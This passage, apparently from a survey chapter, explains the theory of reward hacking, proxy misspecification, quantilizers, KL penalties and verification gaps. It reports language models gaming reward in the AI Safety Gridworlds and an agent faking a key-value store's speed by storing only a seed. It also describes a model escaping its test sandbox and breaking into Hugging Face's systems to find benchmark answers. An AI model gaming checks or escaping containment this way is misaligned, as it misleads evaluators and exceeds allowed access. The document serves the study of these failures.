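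The path must avoid any reward under which all policies tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the theorem on this point, because no such path exists if all the visit counts lie on a single line. In the simplest case, with two policies, a proxy can rank them correctly, reverse them or tie them, and a proxy that ties them is trivial.

This exception is little help to designers, because the construction starts from the true reward, which they don't have. Language models also don't have a finite set of policies, because training continuously adjusts the probabilities they use to pick words. Their policies don't contain an open set either, because a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts. For infinite sets without an open subset, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows a safe proxy and one that doesn't. But the argument about directions also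 applies to a network's parameters. Unless both returns rise fastest in the same direction, some small adjustment to the parameters will raise the proxy return and lower the true one.

### Narrow tasks and broad values

A reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, can be treated as a proxy for everything its designer values. This proxy is neither trivial nor equivalent to those values, so the theorem implies it is hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that reward functions must encode broad human values or risk being hacked, and that encoding them may be intractable. They suggest considering alternatives such as imitation learning. They also recommend using learned rewards only to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating it before deployment.

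Skalse and colleagues caution against strong conclusions, with good reason. Their definition counts any loss, however small, and ignores which policies training is likely to reach. A policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty is enough to make a dishwashing reward hackable, but they point out that an agent is very unlikely to discover it while learning to wash dishes. They worry more about simple behavior with a low proxy score and a high true value. An agent might behave this way early in training, leading developers to trust the proxy before further optimization makes the results worse.

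One remedy is to ignore small disagreements. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for simulators, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective number of steps that count toward the return. Let δ be the simulator's largest error in predicting the next state, measured as the share of probability it puts in the wrong place. If reality and the simulator rank two policies in opposite orders, the two differences in return cannot both exceed

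h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

With δ = 0.001, the limit is about 0.09 out of a possible 10 points when h is 10, and about 9 out of a possible 100 when h is 100. For the same error, the limit is about ten times as large a share of the maximum in the longer task.

A similar guarantee for rewards would require the proxy to stay close to the true reward at every step. But Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that realistic proxies can differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

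### Comparing the result with a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from how designers choose proxies. A designer imagines typical behavior and picks a measure that tracks the goal under that behavior. The definition represents typical behavior with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy:

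J_true(optimized policy) < J_true(base policy)

The proxy is hackable if this holds for a policy that is optimal under it.

Their traffic simulation has a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The true reward is shorter total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. When the researchers optimized the proxy, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true return was −57,380, compared with −2,280 for the base policy. In four other environments, including insulin dosing and chatbot training, the proxy also correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimizing it also lowered the true return.

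The two definitions give different results for the cleaning robot with true values of 1, 1.5 and 3. A proxy that gives one point per room is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. If the base policy flips a fair coin for each room, its expected true return is 2.75, and the correlation between proxy and true reward is about 0.91. The best policy under the proxy cleans all three rooms and earns 5.5, the highest possible true return, so the proxy is not hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Their result is more useful if training reaches the optimum. If training stops early, the robot might still clean the attic and bedroom instead of the kitchen.

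The two definitions also disagree about a reward that is the exact negative of the true one. It is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but is not a proxy under Laidlaw and colleagues'. The definitions are much more similar when only two policies are compared. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition to just a reference policy and the optimized policy. The result is nearly the same as Laidlaw and colleagues' test without the correlation requirement.

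Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation to prove a lower bound on the improvement over the base policy:

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Each improvement is in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. For a robot that always cleans all three rooms, χ² is 7. The bound then guarantees a gain of at least 1.2 points of true value, and the actual gain is 2.75.

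The bound suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty for divergence from the base policy. With such a penalty, the true return ended above the base policy's in all five environments, reaching −1,150 in the traffic simulation. However, these results use the penalty strength that gave the best true return, and designers usually cannot measure the true return. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains policies against a set of rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward.

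The choice of base policy also affects whether an agent counts as harmful. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1, which is worse than flipping coins but better than leaving the house dirty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* sets the threshold for harm at the value people would get if they deployed no agent, so the robot is beneficial by that standard.

### Language models in the AI Safety Gridworlds

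In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds so that language models could read each grid as text and choose moves. Jan Leike and colleagues introduced these small grid environments in 2017. In five of the nine environments, the agent's observed reward differs from a hidden reward that scores how well the agent does what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao measured both rewards directly.

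The researchers first tested four models without further training. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut to the goal crosses a hazardous area. Taking it reduces observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but always reduces hidden reward. All four models favored the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 in observed reward and 13.4 in hidden reward. In Tomato Watering, where an agent can make dry plants look watered, GPT-5-mini's averages were 13.3 observed and 3.4 hidden.

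Çağatan and Zhao call this specification gaming, but the prompts included no task, rewards or safety rules. A model could take the shortest path without any information about its penalty. A high hidden score could also be accidental. In an environment about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 because it misidentified the interruption tile as an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao tested the effect of missing instructions in Boat Race, where the agent should drive laps but can earn reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow tile. Instructing Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden reward from −9.1 to 22.0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.4 without that instruction, so the missing instruction explains only part of the difference.

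The second experiment is better evidence about optimization, because it trained models directly on the observed reward. Çağatan and Zhao used four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their training method compared several runs from the same starting point and reinforced the ones that scored higher. The approximate results for the two larger models were:

| Environment and model | Observed, before | Observed, after | Hidden, before | Hidden, after |
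|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50 | 25 | −56 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −63 | 40 | −63 | 25 |
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24 | 22 | −23 | 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35 | 22 | −29 | 0 |

In Absent Supervisor, the 7-billion-parameter results after training come from two of three runs because the third stalled. The 14-billion-parameter runs in both environments stopped before fully converging.

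Training increased the amount by which observed reward exceeded hidden reward, from at most 6 points to about 15 in Absent Supervisor and 22 in Boat Race. In Absent Supervisor, neither credit for individual steps nor a longer record of past moves removed the problem, and a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut. A small bonus for randomness made no difference in either environment, and a large one made the models' output incoherent.

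But hidden reward also rose in every row of the table, although Çağatan and Zhao write that training fails to improve it. With the untrained model as the base policy, none of these results counts as reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold. The models improved at the task but still fell well short of what the designers wanted.

Boat Race is also unusual because the observed reward did not clearly favor the exploit. Stepping back and forth earned the trained models about 22 points, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.1 by driving laps. The observed and hidden rewards are also on different scales. In the version that *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes, the intended route earns 10 points of observed reward and 20 of hidden reward. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to poor exploration, since the models found the back-and-forth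 trick immediately and never tried a full lap. More thorough exploration might therefore have helped in Boat Race, but it would not be enough in Absent Supervisor, where the shortcut earns more observed reward than the safe path whenever the supervisor is away.

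## How small omissions become large losses under optimization

Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability counts any loss of true value, however small, but leaves open how large the loss can become. The best-known answer, from *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009), is that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. An agent that lacked just one of those values could still produce a worthless future.

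Yudkowsky gives three examples. An agent that shares every human value except the dislike of boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another might value the feelings that people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about. It would feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. A third might value everything humans value except conscious experience, and make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is not sure that the third agent is possible.

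Yudkowsky rejects the objection that any intelligent mind would avoid repetition because trying new things is useful. He argues that it is useful only up to a point, after which most agents would repeat the best option they had found. People want novelty for its own sake because of how they happened to evolve.

The essay claims only that more than one value would be fatal to omit, not that every value would be. It argues entirely from examples, and the values in them depend on one another. Discoveries, for instance, lose most of their worth if nobody enjoys them. Suppose a future has two components, each worth up to 10. If its total value is their sum, losing one component leaves half of the best possible total, but if it is their product, losing one leaves nothing. Yudkowsky's examples resemble the product, and the claim is much weaker for values that simply add up.

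### Attributes that compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why an agent would actively damage a value left out of its objective, rather than just ignore it. The paper describes the world by a list of attributes that people care about. Increasing any attribute raises true value but also uses more of a limited resource, so beyond some point one attribute can grow only if another shrinks. Each attribute also has a minimum. A robot receives a proxy for true value that depends on only some of the attributes, and it gradually changes the world to raise that proxy as far as it can.

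Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The system begins with high diversity and well-being. If no attribute can fall below zero, one possible course of events is:

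| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimization helps at first, because revenue and quality start out too low. It continues past the best point because the proxy is still rising. In the last step, revenue and quality gain only 0.07 each, while diversity and well-being each lose 1.

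Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then increase, so the robot could not yet have reached the state that maximizes it.

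Driving an omitted attribute to its floor may do only limited harm, but a second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. For every level of true value, the states that the resources allow and that are worth at least that much must form a compact set, meaning one that is bounded and includes its boundary. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction must either be impossible or bring true value below that level. Optimizing the proxy then eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. Diminishing returns tend to produce this situation, since each further gain in one attribute then requires giving up more of the others or adds less value.

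A two-attribute example from Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, is useful for seeing what the floor does. Let x be the amount of happiness in the world and y the amount of beauty. True value is x + y, and resources require that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best choice is about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. A robot that maximizes happiness alone drives beauty to its floor. If the floor is 0, happiness and the total are both 4.25. If the floor is −100, the robot gains another 0.07 of happiness, reaching 4.32, but the total falls to about −95.7.

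### When the loss is real

Neth objects that the second theorem does not establish how low the floors are. With a floor of 0, a world that starts with 2 of each attribute has a true value of 4 and ends at 4.25, so optimizing the wrong thing makes it slightly better. If the world starts with 3 of each, its true value falls from 6 to 4.25.

The compactness condition is also too strict, because it excludes any true value function that has a lowest possible level. If no state can be worth less than zero, the set of states worth at least zero includes every state that the resources allow, and that set is unbounded once the floors are set aside. Yet proxies can still fail when there is a limit on how bad things can get. Neth shows this by passing the total of happiness and beauty through an S-shaped curve that always lies between 0 and 1. The ranking of states does not change and the robot ends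 up in the same corner, but the theorem no longer applies.

Neth proposes two replacements, Minimal Balance and Actual Balance. Minimal Balance requires that at least one omitted attribute be above its floor in every state that is best for people, so optimizing the proxy cannot lead to the best outcome. Actual Balance is stronger, requiring that some omitted attribute be above its floor today and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor be worse than today's. Fully optimizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than when they started.

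Neth applies the idea to a university department that maximizes its number of publications. At first the department may do more good research, but later its members flood journals with variations of the same paper. If no number of papers could make up for a complete lack of significance, Actual Balance holds and the policy eventually does harm. The condition needs only a ranking of states, so people can accept it without believing that value has a precise numerical scale. Like the original theorems, though, it describes the long run and doesn't indicate how soon things get worse.

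The size of the loss matters when designers decide whether to use a proxy. In the happiness example with a floor of 0, optimizing the proxy loses about 2.4 points relative to the best outcome. Discovering and optimizing the true values would be worthwhile if the effort and resources required were worth less than that. The robot still delivers 64 percent of the best possible total, far more than "almost nothing of worth". An omission therefore produces a loss as large as Yudkowsky describes only if the floor is very low or the other values depend on the omitted one.

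Neth also points out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only subset proxies, which leave out some attributes. Designers may instead use a quantity they do not value, such as step count, because it correlates with one they do, such as health. The first theorem covers that case too, because its proof does not require people to value what the proxy measures. The theorem does not cover a proxy that includes every attribute but gives them the wrong weights.

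### One wrong rating among many

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that even a flawless specification would not guarantee a flawless system, because approximation, estimation and optimization errors keep trained models from satisfying their objectives perfectly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how much damage small errors of this kind could do.

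In their model, researchers train an agent until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, then deploy it to optimize the world. Greater optimizing power concentrates probability on the states that the agent rates highest. One standard way to represent this is a Boltzmann optimizer, which gives state x the probability

P(x) = p(x) × e^(k × g(x)) / Z

Here p(x) is the initial probability of state x, g(x) is the agent's rating of that state, k is the optimizing power, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if expected human value falls to its lowest possible level as k grows without limit. The fall must happen for every starting distribution that gives all states some chance and for every kind of optimizer, not just this one.

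In the simplest case, an agent controls two railway switches. People prefer both trains to go straight. Turning one train causes a delay, and turning both causes a crash.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three settings out of four. If all four are equally likely at first, expected human value is 0.5. With a Boltzmann optimizer at k = 10, the chance of a crash is 70 percent and expected human value falls to 0.26. At k = 50, the chance of a crash exceeds 99 percent.

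Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic agent can pass the test if and only if the test allows an error in one state. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, so to rule out such an agent, the researchers would have to bring the share of disagreements below 1 in 1,024. Only an agent whose values exactly match the human values meets that standard.

The result is milder if people consider some states perfect, with a value of 1. A catastrophic agent must then underrate all of those states as well as overrate the worst one, because otherwise an optimizer might settle on a perfect state. If people gave a value of 1 to both trains going straight, a catastrophic agent would have to misrate two of the four states. But an agent that isn't catastrophic in this sense can still be dangerous. If it gave the top rating to both the perfect state and the crash,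 a Boltzmann optimizer that started with equal probabilities would end up choosing each of them half the time.

In the railway example, a developer who checked all four settings would notice the error immediately. The theorem is more worrying when there are too many states to check and the test measures only how often the agent is wrong, not which states it misjudges or how badly.

### A spike that tests can miss

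A test could count only large differences in rating. Cross and colleagues consider this for worlds that vary continuously, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a bounded space. Researchers sample states at random, and the agent passes if the probability that its rating differs from the human value by more than a tolerance α is less than β. They prove that for any human values of this kind and any positive α and β, however small, some catastrophic value function passes.

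The proof constructs the agent's value function by adding a thin spike to the human value function at its lowest point, so the agent rates the worst state above every other. The spike can be made narrow enough that the probability of sampling it is as low as necessary.

Suppose, for example, that each state is a number between 0 and 1, and that its human value equals that number. The agent's ratings are at most 0.01 too low, except in the bottom 0.05 percent of states, where they climb steeply to reach 1 at state 0. A researcher who tests 1,000 states at random has about a 60 percent chance of finding no rating off by more than 0.01.

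A Boltzmann optimizer that starts with all states equally likely then gives the following results:

| Optimizing power, k | Expected human value |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 |

The spike is slightly higher than everything else but very narrow. Far more good states than bad ones have high ratings, so at moderate power the agent almost always picks a good one. At very high power, even a 0.01 difference in rating outweighs the difference in number. Good results at k = 100 would therefore be poor evidence about results at k = 1,000.

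Researchers could avoid complete catastrophe in some cases by testing the worst state, because a spike exactly there would fail the test. They would need to know in advance which state is worst, and even then the test would offer little protection, because a spike could be right next to that state, where human value is only slightly higher.

### The right attributes at the wrong exchange rate

Cross and colleagues then consider the gap that Neth identified. Their tradeoff proxies rise with every attribute that people care about but may weight the attributes differently than people do. For example, people might value 2a + b while the agent's proxy is a + 2b.

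The size of the loss depends on the choices available. Suppose that a and b share a budget of 10 units. People would spend all of it on a, for a value of 20. The agent spends all of it on b, which people value at 10. This is half the value of the best outcome and the lowest value possible when the whole budget is spent. Suppose instead that a² + b² cannot exceed 100, so each additional unit of one requires giving up increasing amounts of the other. People would choose about 8.9 of a and 4.5 of b. The agent chooses the reverse, which people value at 80 percent of the best outcome.

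The Pareto frontier is the set of states where no attribute can increase unless another decreases. In general, if the possible states are bounded, a tradeoff proxy can push human value down to a given level exactly when some point on the frontier has human value at or below that level. Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. One point on the frontier has the maximum number of meals and no satisfaction. A proxy can increase with both attributes and still rank this point first.

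Reaching the lowest value of all requires a set of possibilities containing a state that is neither better nor worse in every respect than any other. Cross and colleagues do not consider such sets very natural.

Including an attribute with a badly wrong weight can also be much safer than leaving it out. If beauty in Neth's example can fall as low as −100 and the robot gives it one-thousandth of its true weight, the best choice under that proxy has about 4.32 of happiness and −5.65 of beauty, for a total of −1.3. With no weight on beauty, the total was −95.7. Each further gain in happiness uses more resources than the last, so even a tiny weight on beauty eventually stops the exchange. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers every increasing proxy, including ones designed to favor the worst point on the frontier.

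### Whether training would find such proxies

All three results show that catastrophic proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that the results do not show how often training would produce one. They call the function with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect that, under a demanding test, most natural proxies would be well aligned with people.

An estimate would need a probability distribution over the value functions that training might produce. Evidence suggests that neural networks favor simple functions, and a spike at exactly the worst state looks like a complicated addition to human values. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so a theorist can make any particular function as likely or unlikely as they want by changing the language. Cross and colleagues therefore conclude that a useful estimate would need stronger assumptions about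 how training works.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to every increasing proxy that omits an attribute, so once its conditions hold, the loss does not depend on bad luck. The spike, by contrast, requires an unlucky error in a particular place. Such errors are plausible in learned reward models, which often behave strangely on inputs unlike their training data, but how often they fall on disastrous outcomes is an empirical question.

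Both worries depend on strong optimization. The recommendation system improved the world before it damaged it, and the agent with the spike did well at moderate power. This suggests limiting the optimization as well as improving the proxy.

### Choosing from the top few percent

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a design called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces the proposal, motivates it with an agent that must win money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. A maximizer would choose whichever action earns the most. A quantilizer works as follows:

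1. Start with a base distribution over actions, such as the actions that people would take and how often they would take them.
2. Rank the actions by the proxy.
3. Keep the best-scoring share q of the distribution, for instance the top 1 percent.
4. Choose at random from that share, in proportion to the base probabilities.

This procedure makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was at first:

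P(action) ≤ base probability / q

The same limit applies to any group of actions, including those that turn out to be disastrous. If people would take a disastrous action once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1 percent takes one at most once in 10,000. This holds even if the proxy ranks the disastrous actions first, in which case a maximizer would always take one. According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that quantilizing gives the highest proxy score possible under a fixed limit on how much more likely any action can become.

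In the spike example, a quantilizer's results depend heavily on q. If every state is equally likely under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 1 percent almost always chooses one of the truly best states. About one choice in 1,000 falls in the spike, and expected human value is 0.99. A quantilizer with a very small q is close to being a maximizer. If q is one in a million, the top share lies entirely inside the spike, and the quantilizer always picks one of the worst states.

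The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If one ordinary action in 1,000 is disastrous, quantilizing with q = 1 percent only limits the chance of disaster to one in ten. For fully general, autonomous tasks, where actions may have complex effects far into the future, *When to use quantilization* describes pure imitation of people (q = 100 percent) as theoretically safe, but a system that only imitates people could become faster than they are, not better at thinking. The limits also multiply over time, so a system that quantilizes each of ten successive steps with q = 10 percent could make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution.

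### A poor proxy under light pressure

Limiting optimization is useful only if some amount of it improves on doing nothing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that some optimization can do better than doing nothing, even when the proxy contains very little information about the true reward. The paper calls this result Goldilocks' Law. It also argues that an extremely capable agent would need a huge amount of information to be safe, so the result matters most when designers cannot supply that much.

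They start from policies that all look equally good to someone who knows nothing about either the environment or the true reward. Let P₀ be an even mixture of these policies. The agent then chooses the mixture P that maximizes

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P‖P₀)

The number λ represents optimization pressure. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖P₀), measures how far the new mixture departs from the old one. It is the average, under the new mixture, of the logarithm of the ratio of each policy's new probability to its old one. The solution multiplies each policy's original probability by e raised to λ times its proxy score, then rescales the results to sum to 1, as a Boltzmann optimizer does.

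Marklund and colleagues measure the proxy's information by its mutual information with the true reward, which is the number of bits of information that one gives about the other. They prove that, for any positive limit on this number, some proxy within the limit and some positive λ together achieve a higher value than the starting one. The proof otherwise requires only that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

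The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple η of the true reward plus random noise. A smaller η leaves less information in the proxy. As λ begins to rise from zero, the expected true value changes at the rate

η × (average variance of true value among the starting policies)

This is positive, so sufficiently weak optimization helps. The noise is then as likely to favor a good policy as a bad one, so its effects cancel on average and leave only the faint signal. Strong optimization instead selects policies for which the noise happens to be large.

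The theorem also shows only that some λ gives a gain, without specifying which λ or how large the gain will be. Designers would have to find a suitable λ without being able to measure the true reward. The theorem also concerns a proxy whose errors are unrelated to the true reward, and light pressure does not help with every proxy. In the railway example, the agent's ratings have a slightly negative correlation with human values across the four settings. With a Boltzmann optimizer, expected human value falls from 0.50 to 0.49 as k goes from 0 to 1, with no initial improvement.

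### Why a penalty can miss rare extremes

Developers already use a penalty of this kind in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models against a learned reward model. The penalty reduces the reward as the trained model's KL divergence from the original model grows, which developers hope will limit how far training exploits the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty's success depends on how often those errors are extreme.

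An error distribution is light-tailed if very large errors are extremely rare, as in a normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if they are only moderately rare. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true value. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but have no more true value than the original model.

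When reward errors are heavy-tailed, a model can gain a large amount of average reward while its KL divergence from the original model stays small. Suppose the probability of an error larger than x is 1/x². A model could behave exactly as before 99 percent of the time and, in the remaining 1 percent, produce answers whose reward is too high by at least 10,000. Its average reward would rise by about 200, because errors above 10,000 average 20,000 under this distribution. Such answers originally had a probability of only one in 100 million, but because the model produces them so seldom, the KL divergence would be only about 0.13. If the model instead produced answers with errors above 100 million once in every 10,000 attempts, its average reward would rise by about 20,000 and the KL divergence would fall to about 0.003. People would notice almost no difference, because the model would behave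 as before in nearly every case.

When errors are normally distributed, the KL penalty discourages a model from raising its reward through rare, extreme errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the model must raise its average reward by 1. Shifting the whole distribution upward by 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.5. Producing errors above 10 a tenth of the time raises the average by about as much, but gives a KL divergence of about 5, because such errors were almost impossible to begin with.

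The weakness arises because KL divergence is an average. It weights the logarithm of each action's change in probability by how often the new policy takes that action, so an enormous change to a very rare action adds little to the total. The first of the two heavy-tailed policies makes the exploit a million times as likely as before, whereas a quantilizer with q = 1 percent would limit the increase to a factor of 100. The chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues use is also large for that policy, about 10,000, because it squares the probabilities.

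Kwa and colleagues adapted a search method to measure the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. This is reassuring about the models they measured, but heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world, and Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may have them. Their "catastrophic Goodhart" means that training achieves nothing useful. This is a milder failure than Cross and colleagues' catastrophe, in which the agent brings about the worst available state.

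### Stopping in time and what restraint costs

Developers can also optimize strongly for a while and then stop or change the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show when this works. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained per unit of resource spent on it. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement quality begin with the highest sensitivities, so the proxy should start with them. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop.

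For this method to guarantee improvement, the robot must not waste resources and must change the world slowly enough for people to respond. Without the first condition, a robot could destroy a lot of diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. If the robot can also avoid changing any attribute outside the current proxy, designers can reach the best possible state. At each stage, they include only the most and least sensitive attributes, so that the robot moves resources from one to the other.

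Neth replies that these methods require designers to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and that designers used a proxy because they could not do this. Neth suggests a less demanding rule, called chill optimization, in which people optimize the best proxy they have, stop if things seem to be getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether true value is rising or falling, but even that can be difficult if harm is delayed or something else is affecting the outcome at the same time. The rule also fails if the AI system resists being switched off. Some optimizers give people no time to react, such as one that moves directly to its top-rated state without a gradual decline, which Cross and colleagues' definition includes.

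Each of these limits reduces what an AI system can achieve. The quantilizer is the clearest example, because the formula that limits the probability of disasters limits the probability of breakthroughs in the same way. If people acting normally would find a cure for some cancer once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1 percent would find it at most once in ten billion. According to *When to use quantilization*, the method suits tasks for which performing somewhat better than a person is enough.

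Marklund and colleagues think superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at virtually everything, is promising because it could do what people do not know how to do. A designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Keeping the agent close to familiar behavior rules out many harmful strategies, but it may also rule out the cure. They consider it an open problem to reduce the risk without losing the capability. One approach they suggest is for the agent to keep learning people's preferences as it acts, so that designers do not have to specify everything in advance.

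## What checking can establish about form, written rules and intent

Limiting optimization reduces the harm that a flawed proxy can do. Developers can also check what a system produces before anyone relies on it. Such a check may answer up to three questions:

- Is the output well formed? A compiler, for example, rejects a program with a missing bracket.
- Does the behavior meet the written rules? Developers use unit tests and proof checkers to find out.
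- Do the rules capture what people wanted?

Verification checks whether an output has the right form and follows the written rules. Validation checks whether the rules, or a system built to them, do what people wanted. A malformed output and a broken rule are both syntactic violations, because someone who knew only the rules could detect them. Only validation can reveal a semantic violation, such as the boat in CoastRunners circling to collect points instead of finishing the race.

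Syntactic violations can be hard to find. A sorting program that fails only on lists of more than a million items breaks a written rule but would pass a test suite of short lists.

Logicians and programmers call the text of a program its syntax and what the program does its semantics. In this sense, whether a program sorts its input is a semantic question, and a proof checker can settle it. But the checker compares the program only with a written specification, so it can miss the program's failure to do what people wanted.

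### A sorting program

Suppose a developer trains an AI system to write a function that sorts a list of numbers, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each attempt. The developer's first rule is that the output must be in order. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the numbers in the output, this means

yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every neighboring pair

A function that always returns an empty list meets this rule, because an empty list has no neighboring pairs. The checker accepts the function, and the proof is valid. The developer then adds rules one at a time, and each new version still lets something through:

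| Rules so far | A function that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | Returns an empty list |
| It also contains the same items as the input | Turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 |
| It also contains each item the same number of times | Tries every possible ordering until one is sorted |
| The function also finishes within a time limit | Sorts the list, then deletes the file it came from |

The function that tries every ordering always gives the right answer eventually. But 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so at a billion orderings per second it could take 77 years. Rules about the output alone cannot exclude this function or the one that deletes the file.

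Each repair requires someone who already knows what the function is for. The owner of a mailing list may want duplicates removed, while a cashier sorting payments needs to keep them all, yet both could write the first two rules in the table. A function that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 is then right for the mailing list owner and wrong for the cashier. A checker that sees only the rules and the function, however powerful, must give both people the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them if taken as a judgment of what they wanted.

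A checker can catch more departures from intent if it uses information beyond the written rules. A language model reviewing the function that returns an empty list could flag it because people who ask for a sorted list want their items back. The model would be inferring intent from what it learned from human writing, and whether to keep duplicates would still be a guess.

### Gaps in the requirements and in the model of the environment

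A check also depends on assumptions about where the program will run. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, separate these assumptions from the requirements. The requirement gap is the difference between what the people responsible for a program want and the requirements they wrote down. The model gap is the difference between the real world and the check's model of it, such as a set of test inputs or a simulated network.

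The main example is a key-value store, a database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. An AI agent had to make one faster. The benchmark filled the store with predictable values, so the agent's version kept only the seed, the starting number from which it could regenerate them. This version handled about six times as many requests as before and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the values users gave it.

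The requirement gap was an unwritten rule that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. Krentsel and colleagues remark that few people would think to state this, and that they hadn't either. The model gap was that the benchmark's values were predictable, while real users' values are not. Unpredictable test values would have exposed this trick, but the requirement would still have been missing. If the requirement had been added instead, a test limited to the benchmark's values still could not have detected the breach.

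Some failures involve only one of the gaps. One optimizer had to balance the load among the specialized subnetworks of an AI model, and it improved its score by sending some of them no traffic. Krentsel and colleagues attribute this entirely to the requirements, which did not state that every subnetwork must do some work. Conversely, a proof that a storage program survives crashes may assume that the disk saves data when instructed to, but a real disk may not.

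Both gaps contributed to a security breach in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model exploited an unknown flaw in its isolated test environment to reach the internet. It then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the benchmark's solutions. The task rewarded finding solutions without requiring the model to work them out inside the test environment, and the evaluators wrongly assumed the environment was sealed.

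A formal proof establishes that a program meets its requirements in every situation that the model of the environment allows, but it can close neither gap. This is still a strong guarantee, and engineers have obtained it for real systems, including the operating-system kernel seL4. A proof eliminates what Krentsel and colleagues call the evaluation gap, where a check accepts a program that breaks a written requirement under conditions the check was meant to cover. Tests often leave this gap because they check only some cases. In an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, 7.8 percent of the repairs graded as correct failed the developers' own tests.

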